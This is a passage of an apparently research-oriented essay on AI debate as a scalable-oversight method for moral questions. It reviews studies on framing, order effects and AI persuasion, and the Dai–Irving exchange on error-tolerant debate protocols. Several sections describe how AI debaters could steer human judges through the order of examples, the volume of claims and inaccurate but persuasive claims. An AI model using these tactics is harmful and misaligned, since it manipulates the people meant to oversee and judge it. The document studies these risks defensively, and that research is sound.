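Thibaut, Walker and Lind had no independent standard for a correct verdict. Damaska objects that the judges who followed their bias may have been right and those who resisted it wrong. If the earlier cases had gone three to one against the defendants, evenly balanced facts about the tavern would give a judge no reason to depart from those odds, and she could reasonably conclude that guilt was more likely.

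Damaska also denies that the experiment tested the discovery of facts. He argues that how fast a car was going is a question of fact, while deciding whether its driver was careless requires applying a legal standard, and "true" means something different there. The student judges, who were apparently meant to accept all fifty statements, had to decide whether the man had used more force than he thought necessary, or more than a reasonable person would have thought necessary. Damaska therefore compares what they heard to closing arguments rather than evidence.

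That makes it a poor study of fact-finding but a fairly good match for the woman's question, which agreement on the facts would not settle. But the match is weaker in one way, because the experimenters had created the judges' bias minutes earlier. Someone who has opposed abortion for thirty years may not discount an advocate on her own side as those judges did.

Diamond and Zeisel complain that these experiments exaggerated the difference between American and European courts. In Europe, too, lawyers for both sides take part in trials, although the judge asks most of the questions. The exaggeration matters less for AI debate, since a developer can build either extreme. Diamond and Zeisel also report that the side heard last influenced the judges more.

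Yet the first side can gain an advantage too. Scientific American's *Tentative Verdicts Distort Jurors' Final Decisions* describes experiments in which Carlson and Russo gave 126 students the documents from a mock civil case and 122 the documents from a mock criminal one. Although the students watched a video, made for real jurors, that asked them not to reach hasty conclusions, they still interpreted new evidence in light of whichever verdict they were leaning towards. A debate judge may therefore interpret the second debater's arguments in the first debater's favour. Which advantage is stronger probably depends on the case, so a researcher can't assume that any fixed speaking order is fair.

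### What happens to the advocates

An opponent can also change what an advocate presents. In another of the experiments that Diamond and Zeisel review, students playing lawyers spent points that counted towards their pay on facts about a case. Some earned more if their client won, and others if the judge reached a fair and accurate decision. When only a quarter of the facts favoured their client, the partisan lawyers bought more facts than the others. The partisans also gave a less slanted presentation when they faced another partisan, perhaps because a lawyer who expects her opponent to reveal an unfavourable fact prefers to mention it first. An AI debater trained against a capable opponent could learn to do the same.

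But partisanship can also distort the evidence itself. In 1980 Blair Sheppard and Neil Vidmar published two studies in which students watched a film of a fight and then talked to another student, who played either a lawyer for one side or a neutral investigator. A week later the witnesses, 52 in the first study and 51 in the second, testified about what they had seen. Witnesses interviewed by a partisan lawyer tended to slant their testimony towards the lawyer's client, and the slant influenced people who knew nothing else about the fight. However, partisan lawyers with little inclination to manipulate others often obtained testimony that hurt their own client.

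In the reading-comprehension debates, debaters could not do this to the story because software checked their quotations. In a moral debate, much of the evidence is the judge's own reactions to imagined cases, so the debaters are in effect questioning her as a witness. One might ask her to picture the being enjoying a quiet evening, and the other to picture it waking in pain for the thousandth time. Both could be honest descriptions of a life that is barely good. She would then treat her reaction as her own intuition and might not notice how much the description had contributed to it.

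Taking a side also seems to change what advocates believe. USC Gould, the law school of the University of Southern California, describes a study in which people investigated whether a student had committed academic dishonesty, working for the prosecution, the defence, or the judge and both parties. Everyone was told to be fair and unbiased, but those working for the prosecution were considerably more likely than those working for the defence to conclude that the student was guilty. *The Adversarial Bias* (2025), a review article, argues that an adversarial role distorts both what legal actors believe and how they interpret evidence. So even if judges could detect sincerity, they might learn only which side an advocate had been assigned.

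Two advocates may also have a common interest in leaving something out. Damaska points out that relevant information may never reach the court if neither party wants to raise it. In the debate about the barely good life, neither debater has a reason to tell the woman that the question may be badly posed, or that the answer may depend on what else the creator could have made. She could raise either point herself only if she thought of it and the protocol allowed her to ask questions.

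A further problem arises when advocates care about how much they win as well as whether they win. Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz (2016) built a mathematical model of a court that chooses between two interpretations of the evidence. A more extreme interpretation is less likely to win but is worth more if it does. Suppose a claimant has a 60 per cent chance of winning £120 with a moderate story and a 40 per cent chance of winning £200 with an extreme one. The moderate story is worth £72 on average and the extreme one £80, so she gains on average by exaggerating. In their model, when the court can't tell perfectly which interpretation is more likely, its decisions favour the party whose interpretation is less likely and more extreme.

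Michael and colleagues' debate protocol avoids this trade-off by fixing the two answers in advance and rewarding each debater only according to the judge's final credence. The trade-off could return if the AI systems, or whoever deployed them, had a stake in what people did after the verdict.

Hearing two advocates also makes a trial feel fairer, whether or not it improves the verdict. Diamond and Zeisel report that students in the United States, England, France and Germany all preferred the adversary procedure, and that having two lawyers was the only feature that increased onlookers' satisfaction. If a developer asked judges whether debate had protected them, they might therefore say yes even if it had not.

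### Free speech and public safety

Political scientists have come closer to comparing people who hear one side with people who hear both. They study framing, which means presenting an issue in a way that emphasizes one consideration. For example, a rally by an extremist group can be presented as a matter of free speech or of public safety. People who hear only about free speech tend to be more willing to allow the rally.

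Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault, in *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing* (2004), argued that most framing experiments presented only one side of an issue, while people usually hear both in real politics. They asked Americans about a rally of this kind and about government spending on the poor. Some people heard one frame, some the opposing frame, and some both. A single frame could pull people towards an answer that conflicted with their general political values. When people heard both frames, their answers followed those values more closely.

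We would want something close to this for the woman. Alone, she might not have seen that the question involves weighing the being's gladness to exist against a creator's responsibility for what it makes. Once she has heard both arguments, she can decide which matters more to her. The second argument would be useful even if she learned nothing new about the world from it.

Dennis Chong and James Druckman found a less reassuring pattern in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), which studied the opinions of adults and college students on a similar rally and on a proposal to limit urban growth. They first had other people rate the persuasiveness of various arguments, and used the ratings to separate strong frames from weak ones. On urban growth, protecting open space was a strong frame for the limits, and their economic cost was a strong frame against them. A weaker argument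 against the limits was that ordinary voters lacked the competence to decide such an issue.

Strong frames on opposite sides tended to offset each other, but a strong frame prevailed over a weak one. Repetition mattered less than strength. The two studies are compatible if Sniderman and Theriault used frames of roughly equal strength. In that case, the protection they found came from the balance between the two sides, and adding an opposing frame would not guarantee it.

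Strength here means only that people found an argument persuasive, so an appeal to an unfounded fear could count as stronger than a sound argument that takes ten minutes to follow. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, note that earlier research has rarely found a correlation between how persuasive people think a message is and how much it changes attitudes. Chong and Druckman's broad division into strong and weak frames, however, did predict which ones moved opinion. A developer who wants two equally strong debaters would still do better to measure how much each changes people's minds than to ask a panel which sounds more convincing.

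### How much a single AI persuader moves people

The advocates in these experiments were students who read out facts or people who wrote short statements. Current AI systems are much more persuasive than most people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a person or an AI system, and then rated it again. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The table shows how much more their agreement rose than that of people who had chatted about something unrelated to politics.

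| Persuader | Increase in agreement |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points |
| The same group of debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI systems | 13.9 points |

The elite debaters included four world champions. They had chosen the positions they expected to argue best and had been paid for about eight hours of preparation. AI still beat them by 4.6 to 6.0 points, depending on the analysis. Of the people who initially opposed the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24 to 34 per cent across the groups of human persuaders. In the last experiment, AI raised charity donations from a £1 bonus by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

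Among people who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months later, the effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But a developer who collects verdicts as soon as the conversation ends would be training on verdicts that reflect the larger effect.

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI systems' advantage to volume. The AI systems' replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the elite debaters, and contained about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When limited to roughly the length and speed of human replies, the AI made about 12 claims and did no better than the coached debaters. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and people were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had made things up when more of the claims were false.

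A human opponent would be at a serious disadvantage against an unrestricted AI system, since answering 37 claims takes longer than making them. Coaching helped little, even though it showed the debaters what the AI would have said in their place. A developer could equalise the volume of argument by using a second AI system as the opponent and giving both sides the same word limit. Moral arguments contain fewer checkable claims, so AI may have a smaller advantage over people there, or it may produce more arguments instead.

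These experiments measured how far AI can push people in one direction, but the steering effect S also requires the push in the other direction, and AI did not argue against the same positions. A study of the 2024 American presidential election tested both directions by having about 2,300 people talk for roughly six minutes to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, chosen at random (Smithsonian Magazine, *Can Chatting With an AI Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs*). On a 100-point scale, the bot supporting Harris moved Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, and the bot supporting Trump moved Harris voters 1.51 points towards him (AIhub, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction*, 2026). Opinions about famous candidates may well be harder to move than opinions about a policy.

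*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that talking to an AI system was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message written by the same model. Competing frames that balance each other in written messages might not do so in conversation, where each system can keep adapting to the judge's doubts.

### When the judge supplies the second side

Pairs of AI debaters have argued factual questions before the same human judge, as in the detective-story debates by Liu and colleagues. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, each person talked to one persuader at a time. *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation* (Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026) describes a political experiment closer to debate, with two advocates, one of whom was the participant.

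In one experiment, 527 Americans were assigned to argue for or against their own view on an issue such as postal voting. Most argued with a chatbot that took the opposite side, and 58 wrote an essay alone. People who defended their own view against the chatbot moved further towards the other side than people who defended it in an essay (p = .017). When people argued against their own view and the chatbot defended it, their opinions moved no more than those of people who argued against their own view in an essay.

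Everyone who talked to the chatbot met arguments for both sides, but people moved further from their original view when the chatbot argued against it than when they argued against it themselves (a difference of 0.20 standard deviations, p = .021). This is surprising because earlier research had suggested that people persuade themselves more effectively than others do. The chatbot may have been the better advocate, and it may also have produced arguments that people had not thought of. The comparison with the essays is weaker evidence than the comparison between the two kinds of conversation because few people wrote essays.

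### Three things that can happen when people hear both sides

In a hypothetical experiment, 100 judges hear a debate between answers A and B, with half leaning towards each answer beforehand. A's advocate is more skilful than B's. The advocates then swap sides, and the researcher repeats the debate with comparable judges.

| What the debate does | Choose A, of the 50 who leaned to A | Choose A, of the 50 who leaned to B | Total for A | Total for A after the swap | S |
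|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two sides cancel out | 30 | 20 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Judges return to their prior views | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| The more skilful side wins | 45 | 30 | 75 | 25 | 0.5 |

The first two rows have the same totals and the same steering effect, but 40 people changed their minds in the first, 20 in each direction, while nobody did in the second. An unchanged average, such as when two strong frames offset each other, is consistent with either row. To tell them apart, a researcher has to record each judge's view beforehand.

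If the two sides cancel out, the 40 changes might come from careful thought or from something close to a coin toss. If judges return to their prior views, as the 20 readers in the study by Rennard and colleagues did on abortion, the developer could have obtained the same verdicts by asking them before the debate. In Sniderman and Theriault's result, a person can instead discover from two competing arguments which answer fits her values. This matters for the woman, who had no earlier verdict to return to. Hearing both arguments would not protect her if her values were mistaken, or if the single advocate's argument had been a good reason to revise them.

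In the third row, swapping the speakers' sides shows that skill decided many of the verdicts, as it did when o3 debated a weaker model. Chong and Druckman could not run a similar test on their frames, because protecting open space is an argument for limiting growth whoever presents it. When that argument beats a weaker one, it may win because it is a better reason or only because people find it more appealing.

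## Professional philosophers judging moral cases

Most of the people who judged competing arguments in these experiments were students, survey respondents or online workers. A developer might expect philosophers to judge moral questions better, because they consider imaginary cases as part of their work and already know the standard arguments. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested whether philosophers are harder to sway by giving them and other people the same moral cases and varying only the order or the wording.

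### Five people and a runaway boxcar

Two of the cases are versions of the trolley problem. In Switch, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one. In Push, the only way to save the five is to push a hiker with a heavy backpack in front of the boxcar. Most people accept diverting the boxcar but object to pushing the hiker. The usual philosophical explanation is the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than harming someone as a foreseen side effect.

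Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, compared professional philosophers with two other groups. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, reports that in the boxcar cases, people who read Push first usually condemned pushing the hiker and then rated flipping the switch, in Switch, as equally bad. Among those who read Switch first, only about half rated the two cases alike. The order effects were about as large among philosophers as in the other groups, and they were no smaller overall when the analysis was restricted to people with a doctorate in philosophy and a background in ethics.

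In *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman repeated the test with 497 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 who had them in other subjects. Each participant read Switch and either Push or a new case, Drop, in which someone pulls a lever to drop a person into the boxcar's path. Participants rated each action from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad), with 4 as neutral.

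| Case | Average rating when read first | Average rating when read second |
|---|---|---|
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 |

Judging a more disturbing case first was enough to change people's rating of flipping the switch from slightly good to slightly bad. The share of people who rated Push and Switch alike rose from 24 per cent when Switch came first to 45 per cent when it came second. For Drop and Switch, it rose from 46 to 70 per cent.

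Schwitzgebel and Cushman conclude that the effect of order was about the same size for philosophers as for everyone else. However, the published subgroup figures imply that order changed the share of equal ratings by roughly 14 percentage points among philosophers and 27 among the others. This difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = .08), so training may give some protection that the experiment was too small to confirm.

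Any protection that expertise gave was far from complete, and it was not obvious among ethics specialists, the philosophers a developer would most want to hire. Among professors specialising in ethics, 26 per cent rated the two cases alike when Switch came first and 56 per cent did when it came second. Among other philosophers, the share rose only from 42 to 52 per cent, though the difference between the two groups could be due to chance (p = .06). Schwitzgebel and Cushman also did not find smaller order effects among philosophers who already knew the trolley problem, claimed expertise on it, or reported having a stable opinion about it before the experiment.

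### Saved or dead

The 2015 experiment also tested the effect of wording. In one case, an unusual disease will kill 800 people unless the authorities act. One programme will save 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 but otherwise saves nobody. Some participants read this description, while others read about the same programmes in terms of how many people would die. Participants also read a similar pair of options about a nuclear meltdown.

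In the first emergency they read, 79 per cent of philosophers chose the gamble when the description gave the number who would die, and 32 per cent when it gave the number who would be saved. The figures for non-philosophers were 83 and 43 per cent. If advocates of the gamble and of the safe programme could each choose the wording, the steering effect S would be 0.47 for philosophers and 0.40 for non-philosophers. The difference between the groups was not significant.

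Preferring the safe programme when told "200 people will be saved" could be rational for people who read this as "at least 200". Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that philosophers who knew about framing effects presumably understood that the numbers were exact, yet showed effects just as large. That reading should also have affected both emergencies equally, but the wording made less difference in the second, apparently because people's earlier answers influenced their later ones.

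### Telling people to reflect

Half the participants in 2015 were asked for "reflective, considered responses". They were told to think of arguments for and against the position that first attracted them, and to consider how they would respond to other versions or descriptions of the case. They had to wait 15 seconds after reading each case before answering, and could take as long as they liked.

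People given the instructions spent a median of 98 seconds on the first boxcar case, compared with 49 for people without them. They were also less likely to rate the two boxcar cases alike (39 per cent, compared with 54 per cent of the others). But Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no sign that reflection reduced the effects of order or wording, among philosophers or other participants.

This matters for any plan to use considered judgments as a training signal, because slower and more discriminating answers might look better but still depend on which case the judge read first. The instructions also asked people to come up with opposing arguments themselves, which is part of what a second debater is supposed to do for them. But people had only a minute and a half, and the researchers did not check whether anyone had come up with a good opposing argument.

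### Choosing a principle to fit the verdict

A mistaken change of verdict on one case can do more damage if the judge also adopts a general principle to justify it, because she may then carry the mistake into many other cases. After participants had judged all the cases in the 2012 experiment, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked them whether using a person's death as a means of saving several others is morally better than, worse than or the same as causing it as a side effect. They counted "worse" as endorsing the doctrine of double effect.

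Sixty-two per cent of the philosophers who had read Switch before Push endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46 per cent of those who had read Push first (p = .02). The gap widened when the researchers also took into account the order of a second pair of cases, about moral luck, such as drunk driving that kills someone and drunk driving that does no harm. The doctrine was endorsed by 70 per cent of those who read both pairs in the order that encouraged people to see a difference, and by 28 per cent of those who read both in the opposite order. Among people with doctorates and a background in ethics, the figures were 62 and 29 per cent.

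Schwitzgebel interprets this as rationalisation. The order of the cases affected the philosophers' verdicts, and some then picked a principle that justified those verdicts. *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought* describes rationalisation as a search for justifications that begins after a person has reached a conclusion. People who do this need not be lying, since they accept, at least for the moment, that their justifications support their belief. A developer who asked judges to explain their verdicts might therefore receive articulate, sincere explanations that had little to do with how the judges reached their verdicts.

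But the effect on the doctrine of double effect did not replicate. In 2015, 59 per cent of philosophers endorsed it when Switch came first and 62 per cent when Push or Drop did. The confidence interval allows for an effect of at most 6 points in the original direction, compared with 16 points in 2012. Among other differences, half the participants in the later experiment were asked to reflect, and the disease and nuclear cases came just before the question. Only 66 philosophers took part under conditions close to the original, too few for a useful comparison. Still, the figures of 70 and 28 per cent now look much less secure than the effects of order on individual cases.

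In a related 2015 study, researchers asked philosophers and non-philosophers whether harming one person to help several is morally better or worse when the harm is personal and face to face. Of the philosophers who had read Drop, 32 per cent said personal harm was morally better, compared with 22 per cent of those who had read Push. Non-philosophers showed no detectable difference. The effect came from which example the philosophers had read, not from the order of examples, and a debater can choose examples too.

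### What a debater could do with this

Every debate presents its arguments in some order. Even if both debaters write at the same time, the judge reads one speech first, and each debater chooses which example to open with.

Suppose the debater arguing that it is wrong to create the barely good life begins with a breeder who deliberately produces dogs that struggle to breathe, although healthy ones would have been no more trouble. The woman condemns the breeder. The debater then points out that the creator of the barely good life could also have made a better-off creature, and she condemns the creator as well. If she had first considered a couple who have a much-wanted child, knowing that the child's life will be hard but worth living, she might have decided that giving someone a life worth living does not wrong them. She could then have accepted the barely good life and looked for another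 explanation of what the breeder did wrong. Neither opening requires a false statement, so checking the debaters' facts would not reveal the problem.

Order may help one side of a debate more than the other. *Order effects in moral judgment* (2012) argues that order changes people's judgment of an action only when they would normally accept that action and have just considered one they reject. The ratings in the table roughly fit this, since Switch moved by a full point and Push by 0.3. If the pattern holds in debates, the debater arguing that something is wrong will tend to have the advantage, because opening with an action judges reject will shift their judgment more than opening with one they accept.

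A developer can randomise which side speaks first so that speaking order doesn't favour one answer on average. This also guards against an advantage for the second speaker, like the one AI judges seemed to show. But each debater could still choose the order of the examples within a speech.

### Defences of philosophical expertise

Before anyone tested them, philosophers had already argued that the mistakes of untrained people may be poor evidence about philosophers. Rini describes this argument, which has become known as the expertise defence, in *How not to test for philosophical expertise*. It compares philosophers to mathematicians, whom nobody distrusts just because ordinary people have poor intuitions about infinite series. Critics answer that philosophical training probably lacks the kind of feedback that helps people in other fields learn to avoid mistakes.

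Most of the experiments on framing count against the defence. In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann tested moral philosophers and laypeople on five framing effects, following a plan they had preregistered. Overall, framing affected both groups. The effect looked smaller among philosophers, but the difference was not statistically significant.

In one case, making a noise would draw a shark away from five swimmers and towards a fisherman. Only laypeople were significantly affected by whether the question mentioned saving the swimmers or killing the fisherman. The researchers call this a genuine advantage for the philosophers, though they accepted in the discussion below their article that the effect would not remain significant after correcting for the number of tests. Daily Nous' *Philosophers, Concepts, and Cognitive Biases* reports that philosophers were better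 than psychology students at suppressing a word's associations when these did not fit the context, but were no less prone to the bias that this skill should have prevented.

Rini objects to using famous cases at all. An ethicist who has taught the trolley problem for years could remember her usual answer, while a layperson has to work one out. If the order of the cases still affects the ethicist, perhaps she never had a settled answer. Philosophers are supposed to build theories on what John Rawls called considered judgments. His sense of the term is narrower than the one used so far, because it requires the judgments to be confident and stable over time. Philosophers might have unreliable first reactions and still be good at recognising which ones to discard.

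In the 2015 experiment, the effects were no smaller among philosophers who said their opinions were stable. But saying so on a questionnaire is weak evidence of stability. A better test would compare each philosopher's answers with those she gave months earlier. Even if Rini is right, a developer who requires a verdict from every judge would collect unstable reactions along with considered ones. Letting judges abstain might help, provided they know when their opinions are unstable.

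Horne and Livengood (2017), in *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism*, argue that being influenced by an earlier case isn't necessarily a mistake. Someone who has just thought about Push may notice that flipping the switch also kills a person who was in no danger. They call this an updating effect. In an ordering effect, by contrast, people who have seen all the same cases still judge them differently because they saw them in a different order. Horne and Livengood point out that memory and perception are also sensitive to order, and few people would stop trusting those altogether.

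Their distinction matters here because a debate judge gives her verdict after hearing everything. The boxcar ratings came after each case, so they may include updating. Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked about the doctrine of double effect only after everyone had read all the cases, and that result failed to replicate. The evidence that order sways philosophers is therefore weakest for the kind of verdict that a debate produces. Updating is also a less convincing explanation for ethics professors than for laypeople, because probably few of the professors learned something new about the trolley problem while answering a questionnaire.

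### A questionnaire has no opponent

None of these participants heard from an opposing advocate, so the experiments show a weakness that debate would have to correct, but they don't show that debate fails to correct it. Philosophers normally spend far longer than two minutes on a question, and colleagues challenge them if they treat similar cases differently. One could reasonably object that this is a better model of a debate than an online survey is, but none of these studies tested whether such an exchange makes verdicts depend less on order.

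Some indirect evidence supports the objection. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite a 1991 study by Deanna Kuhn in which philosophy graduate students were substantially better than comparison groups at evaluating arguments and evidence. Evaluating arguments is closer to a debate judge's task than reacting to a scenario about a boxcar, and philosophers could be good at it even if their reactions to cases are unstable. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also suggest that changing how people make a choice, or giving them feedback and social support, may reduce bias more than training or reflection does. Giving the judge a second debater would be a change of that kind.

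The opponent in the woman's debate could point out that she judged the breeder first and ask whether she would otherwise have condemned the creator, but this might not be enough. When a reader asked Schwitzgebel what would happen if researchers told philosophers about the order effect, he thought it quite plausible that the effect would shrink. But he thought it might also grow, because people who knew about it might try harder to make their verdicts consistent. The opponent's warning might only make the woman more determined to treat the two cases alike.

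## The dispute over whether debate can work for philosophy

Researchers have not waited for experiments to argue about whether debate can handle philosophical questions. One of the more detailed exchanges began online in May 2025, after *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) set out the assumptions behind using debate to make advanced AI systems safe. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting, and this one was for a system that does AI safety research.

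The sketch assumes that human judges don't make too many systematic errors, and says this will probably be one of the hardest parts to establish. It also says that moral and emotional biases will probably matter less in AI research than elsewhere, so it doesn't claim that debate could settle ethics.

### Wei Dai's objection

Wei Dai, who has written for years about the philosophical problems that AI raises, asked what would happen when debaters asked judges kinds of questions the judges had never considered. A judge might give a confused answer, need a long time to think, or fall for an argument that works like a "jailbreak" prompt on a chatbot. People can use philosophy to deal with unfamiliar questions, but Dai considers it very slow.

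He explains why in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, an essay that the 2018 debate paper partly inspired. A proof can settle a dispute in mathematics, but perhaps no fixed number of rounds of argument would settle every dispute in philosophy. Dai compares philosophy to a computer that may change its output at any time. The computer may eventually reach the right answer and stop changing it, but nobody watching can tell whether the current output is final. Similarly, the woman might decide after three rounds that creating the barely good life is permissible, and then change her mind in the thirtieth.

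Slowness alone is not a strong objection to using debate to protect against steering, because a consultancy that stops after twenty minutes is no more conclusive than a debate. The woman can also say she is 60 per cent confident without claiming to have finished thinking.

Dai's other, more serious worry is that philosophy is path-dependent. He thinks people readily accept bad arguments and are then hard to talk out of them, so their conclusions depend on which ideas they met first. He hopes people left to themselves still make progress, but doubts that the process could withstand much pressure from systems searching for whatever persuades.

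*Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* divides philosophical reasoning into three parts. People propose arguments, evaluate them, and change as a result in ways that affect what they propose and accept next. A developer could train a model to imitate how people evaluate arguments and then search for the arguments it rates highest, but Dai sees no good reason to be confident that leaving out the other two parts is safe. Debate training is similar because the judge evaluates arguments and the debaters search for ones the judge will rate highly. In ordinary life the woman would hear roughly the mix of arguments that other people think of, but a trained debater could start with the one most likely to persuade people like her.

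Dai cites the split between analytic and continental philosophy as evidence of path dependence, along with the confident disagreements among analytic philosophers, who rarely persuade each other. This is weak evidence. The two traditions may have lasted because they ask different questions, or because philosophy departments hire people who resemble their existing members. The experiments in which the order of cases affected philosophers' verdicts support Dai better, though they lasted minutes and nobody tried to persuade the participants to change their verdicts.

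### Reporting that a question is out of range

Geoffrey Irving, who worked on both the safety case and the original debate proposal, broadly agreed with Dai's concerns. He suggested assuming that people are usually right about the kinds of questions they normally meet, and looking for protocols that report uncertainty when a debate moves too far from those questions. He accepted that such a protocol won't be competitive with less cautious methods if the most important questions are too far from them.

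Irving also suggested turning parts of a subject into formal theories, so that less would depend on human judgment. Dai replied that nobody can quickly become confident that such a theory is correct. In decision theory and Solomonoff induction (a mathematical account of ideal prediction), for example, he said formal proposals had looked good until people examined them more closely.

Irving answered that Newtonian physics is also wrong but works over a large range. Its limits began to show long before anyone had relativity or quantum mechanics to replace it. Similarly, a judge who couldn't follow a better theory might still understand an argument that the question lies outside the range where her present theory is reliable, so that theory doesn't settle it.

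Dai objected that people can see that formal theories of rational choice fail on some questions but can't say exactly where they work. He asked what would happen if an AI system used Newtonian physics to answer every physics question, especially if it had adversaries. Irving conceded that his approach works only if people can manage without the better theory, but thought there was a fair chance they could. Dai still thought decision theory was far more confused than the comparison with physics implied.

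A debater could apply Irving's idea to the barely good life by telling the woman that her sense of what counts as harm comes from cases where the victim would otherwise have been better off, whereas this being would otherwise not exist. If she accepts that her intuitions are unreliable here, she can answer "unresolved" whichever side argues better. The steering effect S would then be zero, but the developer would have no verdict to train on.

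It is also harder to tell where moral intuitions stop being reliable. A physicist can measure speeds and distances and check whether they fall within the range where a theory has been tested, but we have no similar scale for moral intuitions. Whether this case is too unusual for them is itself a philosophical question, and a losing debater would have an incentive to say that it is. Irving's answer may be good enough for a developer who can leave the question open, but it is not much help to one who must decide whether to create such beings.

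### Questions with no answer to find

A third commenter thought Dai had combined two problems. Some questions have a true answer that takes a lot of computation to find. Others, which on this view include ethics and decision theory, have no true answer, and people must weigh their intuitions against each other to discover what they want. The commenter expected the first problem to appear sooner in technical subjects than in philosophy, and hoped for solutions that would work for both.

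The commenter sympathised with Dai's fear that people could waste most of the value of the future by choosing the wrong kind of moral deliberation, but saw this as a separate problem from making debate work as a technical method.

That separation makes sense for a system that does safety research. It is much less clear that it makes sense for a developer who trains a model on people's moral verdicts, because debate would then be the method of deliberation. Moral realists would also dispute the classification and put ethics in the first group.

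### How many human errors can a debate tolerate?

Soon afterwards, Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, worked out a version of his proposal. ("Scalable oversight" means ways of supervising AI systems on work that people can't easily judge themselves.) He represents the human judge as a function

H : X → ΔY,

where X is the set of questions, Y is the set of answers, and ΔY is the set of probability distributions over those answers. Someone who gets the same question on different days may answer differently, so H might return a 70 per cent chance of "wrong" and a 30 per cent chance of "permissible".

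The debate stands in for a much longer procedure, M, that consults the judge wherever the argument requires it and is impractical to run in full. The claim is that M(H), the procedure run with the human judge's answers, is safe. M can handle random mistakes by asking enough questions. But if the judge is systematically wrong, asking again produces the same mistake, so M has to reach its conclusion through different questions. Irving considers this a demanding requirement.

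He therefore looks for a protocol that needs only a weaker assumption, that H is wrong on at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from some distribution μ. Nobody has to know which ones. One debater, Alice, defends a statement and the other, Bob, attacks it. Bob chooses a rule R that marks certain questions, and he can replace the judge's answer to any question he has marked, provided that

Pr(R(x) = 1) ≤ ε for x drawn from μ.

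When both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win if and only if she has an argument that is robust to an ε-fraction of errors.

If μ covers 10,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1 per cent, Bob can overrule 100 answers. If Alice's case against creating the barely good life depends on the judge's reactions to five imaginary creators, Bob overrules those five and wins. To beat him, she needs so many separate arguments for her conclusion that he can't block them all. A debater who argued from a few intuitions that creating the being is permissible would lose in the same way. The protocol would then establish neither answer, which amounts to a verdict that the question is unresolved.

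Dai made a similar point with an analogy from computing. Suppose the human judge is replaced by an infallible oracle that can determine whether any program will eventually stop running. Only a tiny fraction of the oracle's answers are relevant to a particular program, so Bob can overrule all the relevant ones. Alice then struggles to establish anything about that program that she couldn't prove without the oracle.

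Dai wasn't sure how relevant the analogy was. It seems to fit some moral questions better than others. So many judgments support the view that torturing people for fun is wrong that Bob would struggle to overrule enough of them, but far fewer bear directly on barely good lives.

The protocol also depends on the choice of μ, which could describe either the questions people normally face or the questions trained debaters end up asking. If people are wrong about 1 per cent of everyday moral questions and debaters learn to ask only those, the judge could be wrong every time. Irving notes that a developer can observe which questions the debaters ask but may not know the natural distribution. A debate about barely good lives would almost immediately reach questions outside ordinary experience.

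Another difficulty is that Bob's rule has to cover a vast number of possible questions. Irving suggests asking a frozen copy of Bob, called Cliff, whether to reject each answer as it comes up. Testing Cliff on a sample of questions from μ would show whether he rejects too many answers. But Cliff would need to have thought through a great deal in advance, and Irving doesn't yet know how to avoid this.

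### Setting the error bound

In the comments on the post, Dai asked how anyone could set ε by experiment when many of the questions have no ground truth to compare with the human answers. Irving suggested that a developer can sometimes get more accurate answers by spending more, for example on teams with more expertise and time, and use these to estimate how often ordinary judges go wrong. Otherwise, he said, the developer can raise ε until the protocol stops making useful progress and then lower it slightly, though he admitted that this option "isn't amazing".

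The first suggestion works only if the larger team doesn't share the ordinary judges' mistakes. That is doubtful in ethics, since philosophers' expertise did little to stop the order and wording of cases from affecting their judgments. The second suggestion has a more basic problem, because it sets ε by what makes the protocol useful rather than by how often judges are wrong. If judges are wrong about 5 per cent of questions but the protocol becomes useless above 2 per cent, the developer will choose a figure just under 2 per cent and the guarantee won't hold.

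A developer could use inconsistent answers to set a lower limit on ε. If someone gives incompatible answers to two descriptions of the same choice, at least one must be wrong, assuming the question has an answer. But the safety claim requires an upper limit, which consistent answers can't establish because people can be consistent and still be wrong.

Another commenter, RogerDearnaley, wanted a more detailed account of human error. People make more mistakes when tired or rushed, and these mistakes are often close to random, but manipulation can produce errors in a predictable direction. A developer who measured ε with rested judges and neutral questions might therefore learn little about how often the same judges make mistakes when a skilled debater chooses the words.

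### Testing the transfer argument

The argument that debate should transfer from checkable facts to philosophy has three premises:

1. A bad position contains a step that someone can refute.
2. A capable opponent will find that step.
3. The judge will recognise the refutation.

If all three are true, whoever defends a bad position will tend to lose. In the spy story they held fairly well, because the opponent could quote passages that contradicted the wrong answer.

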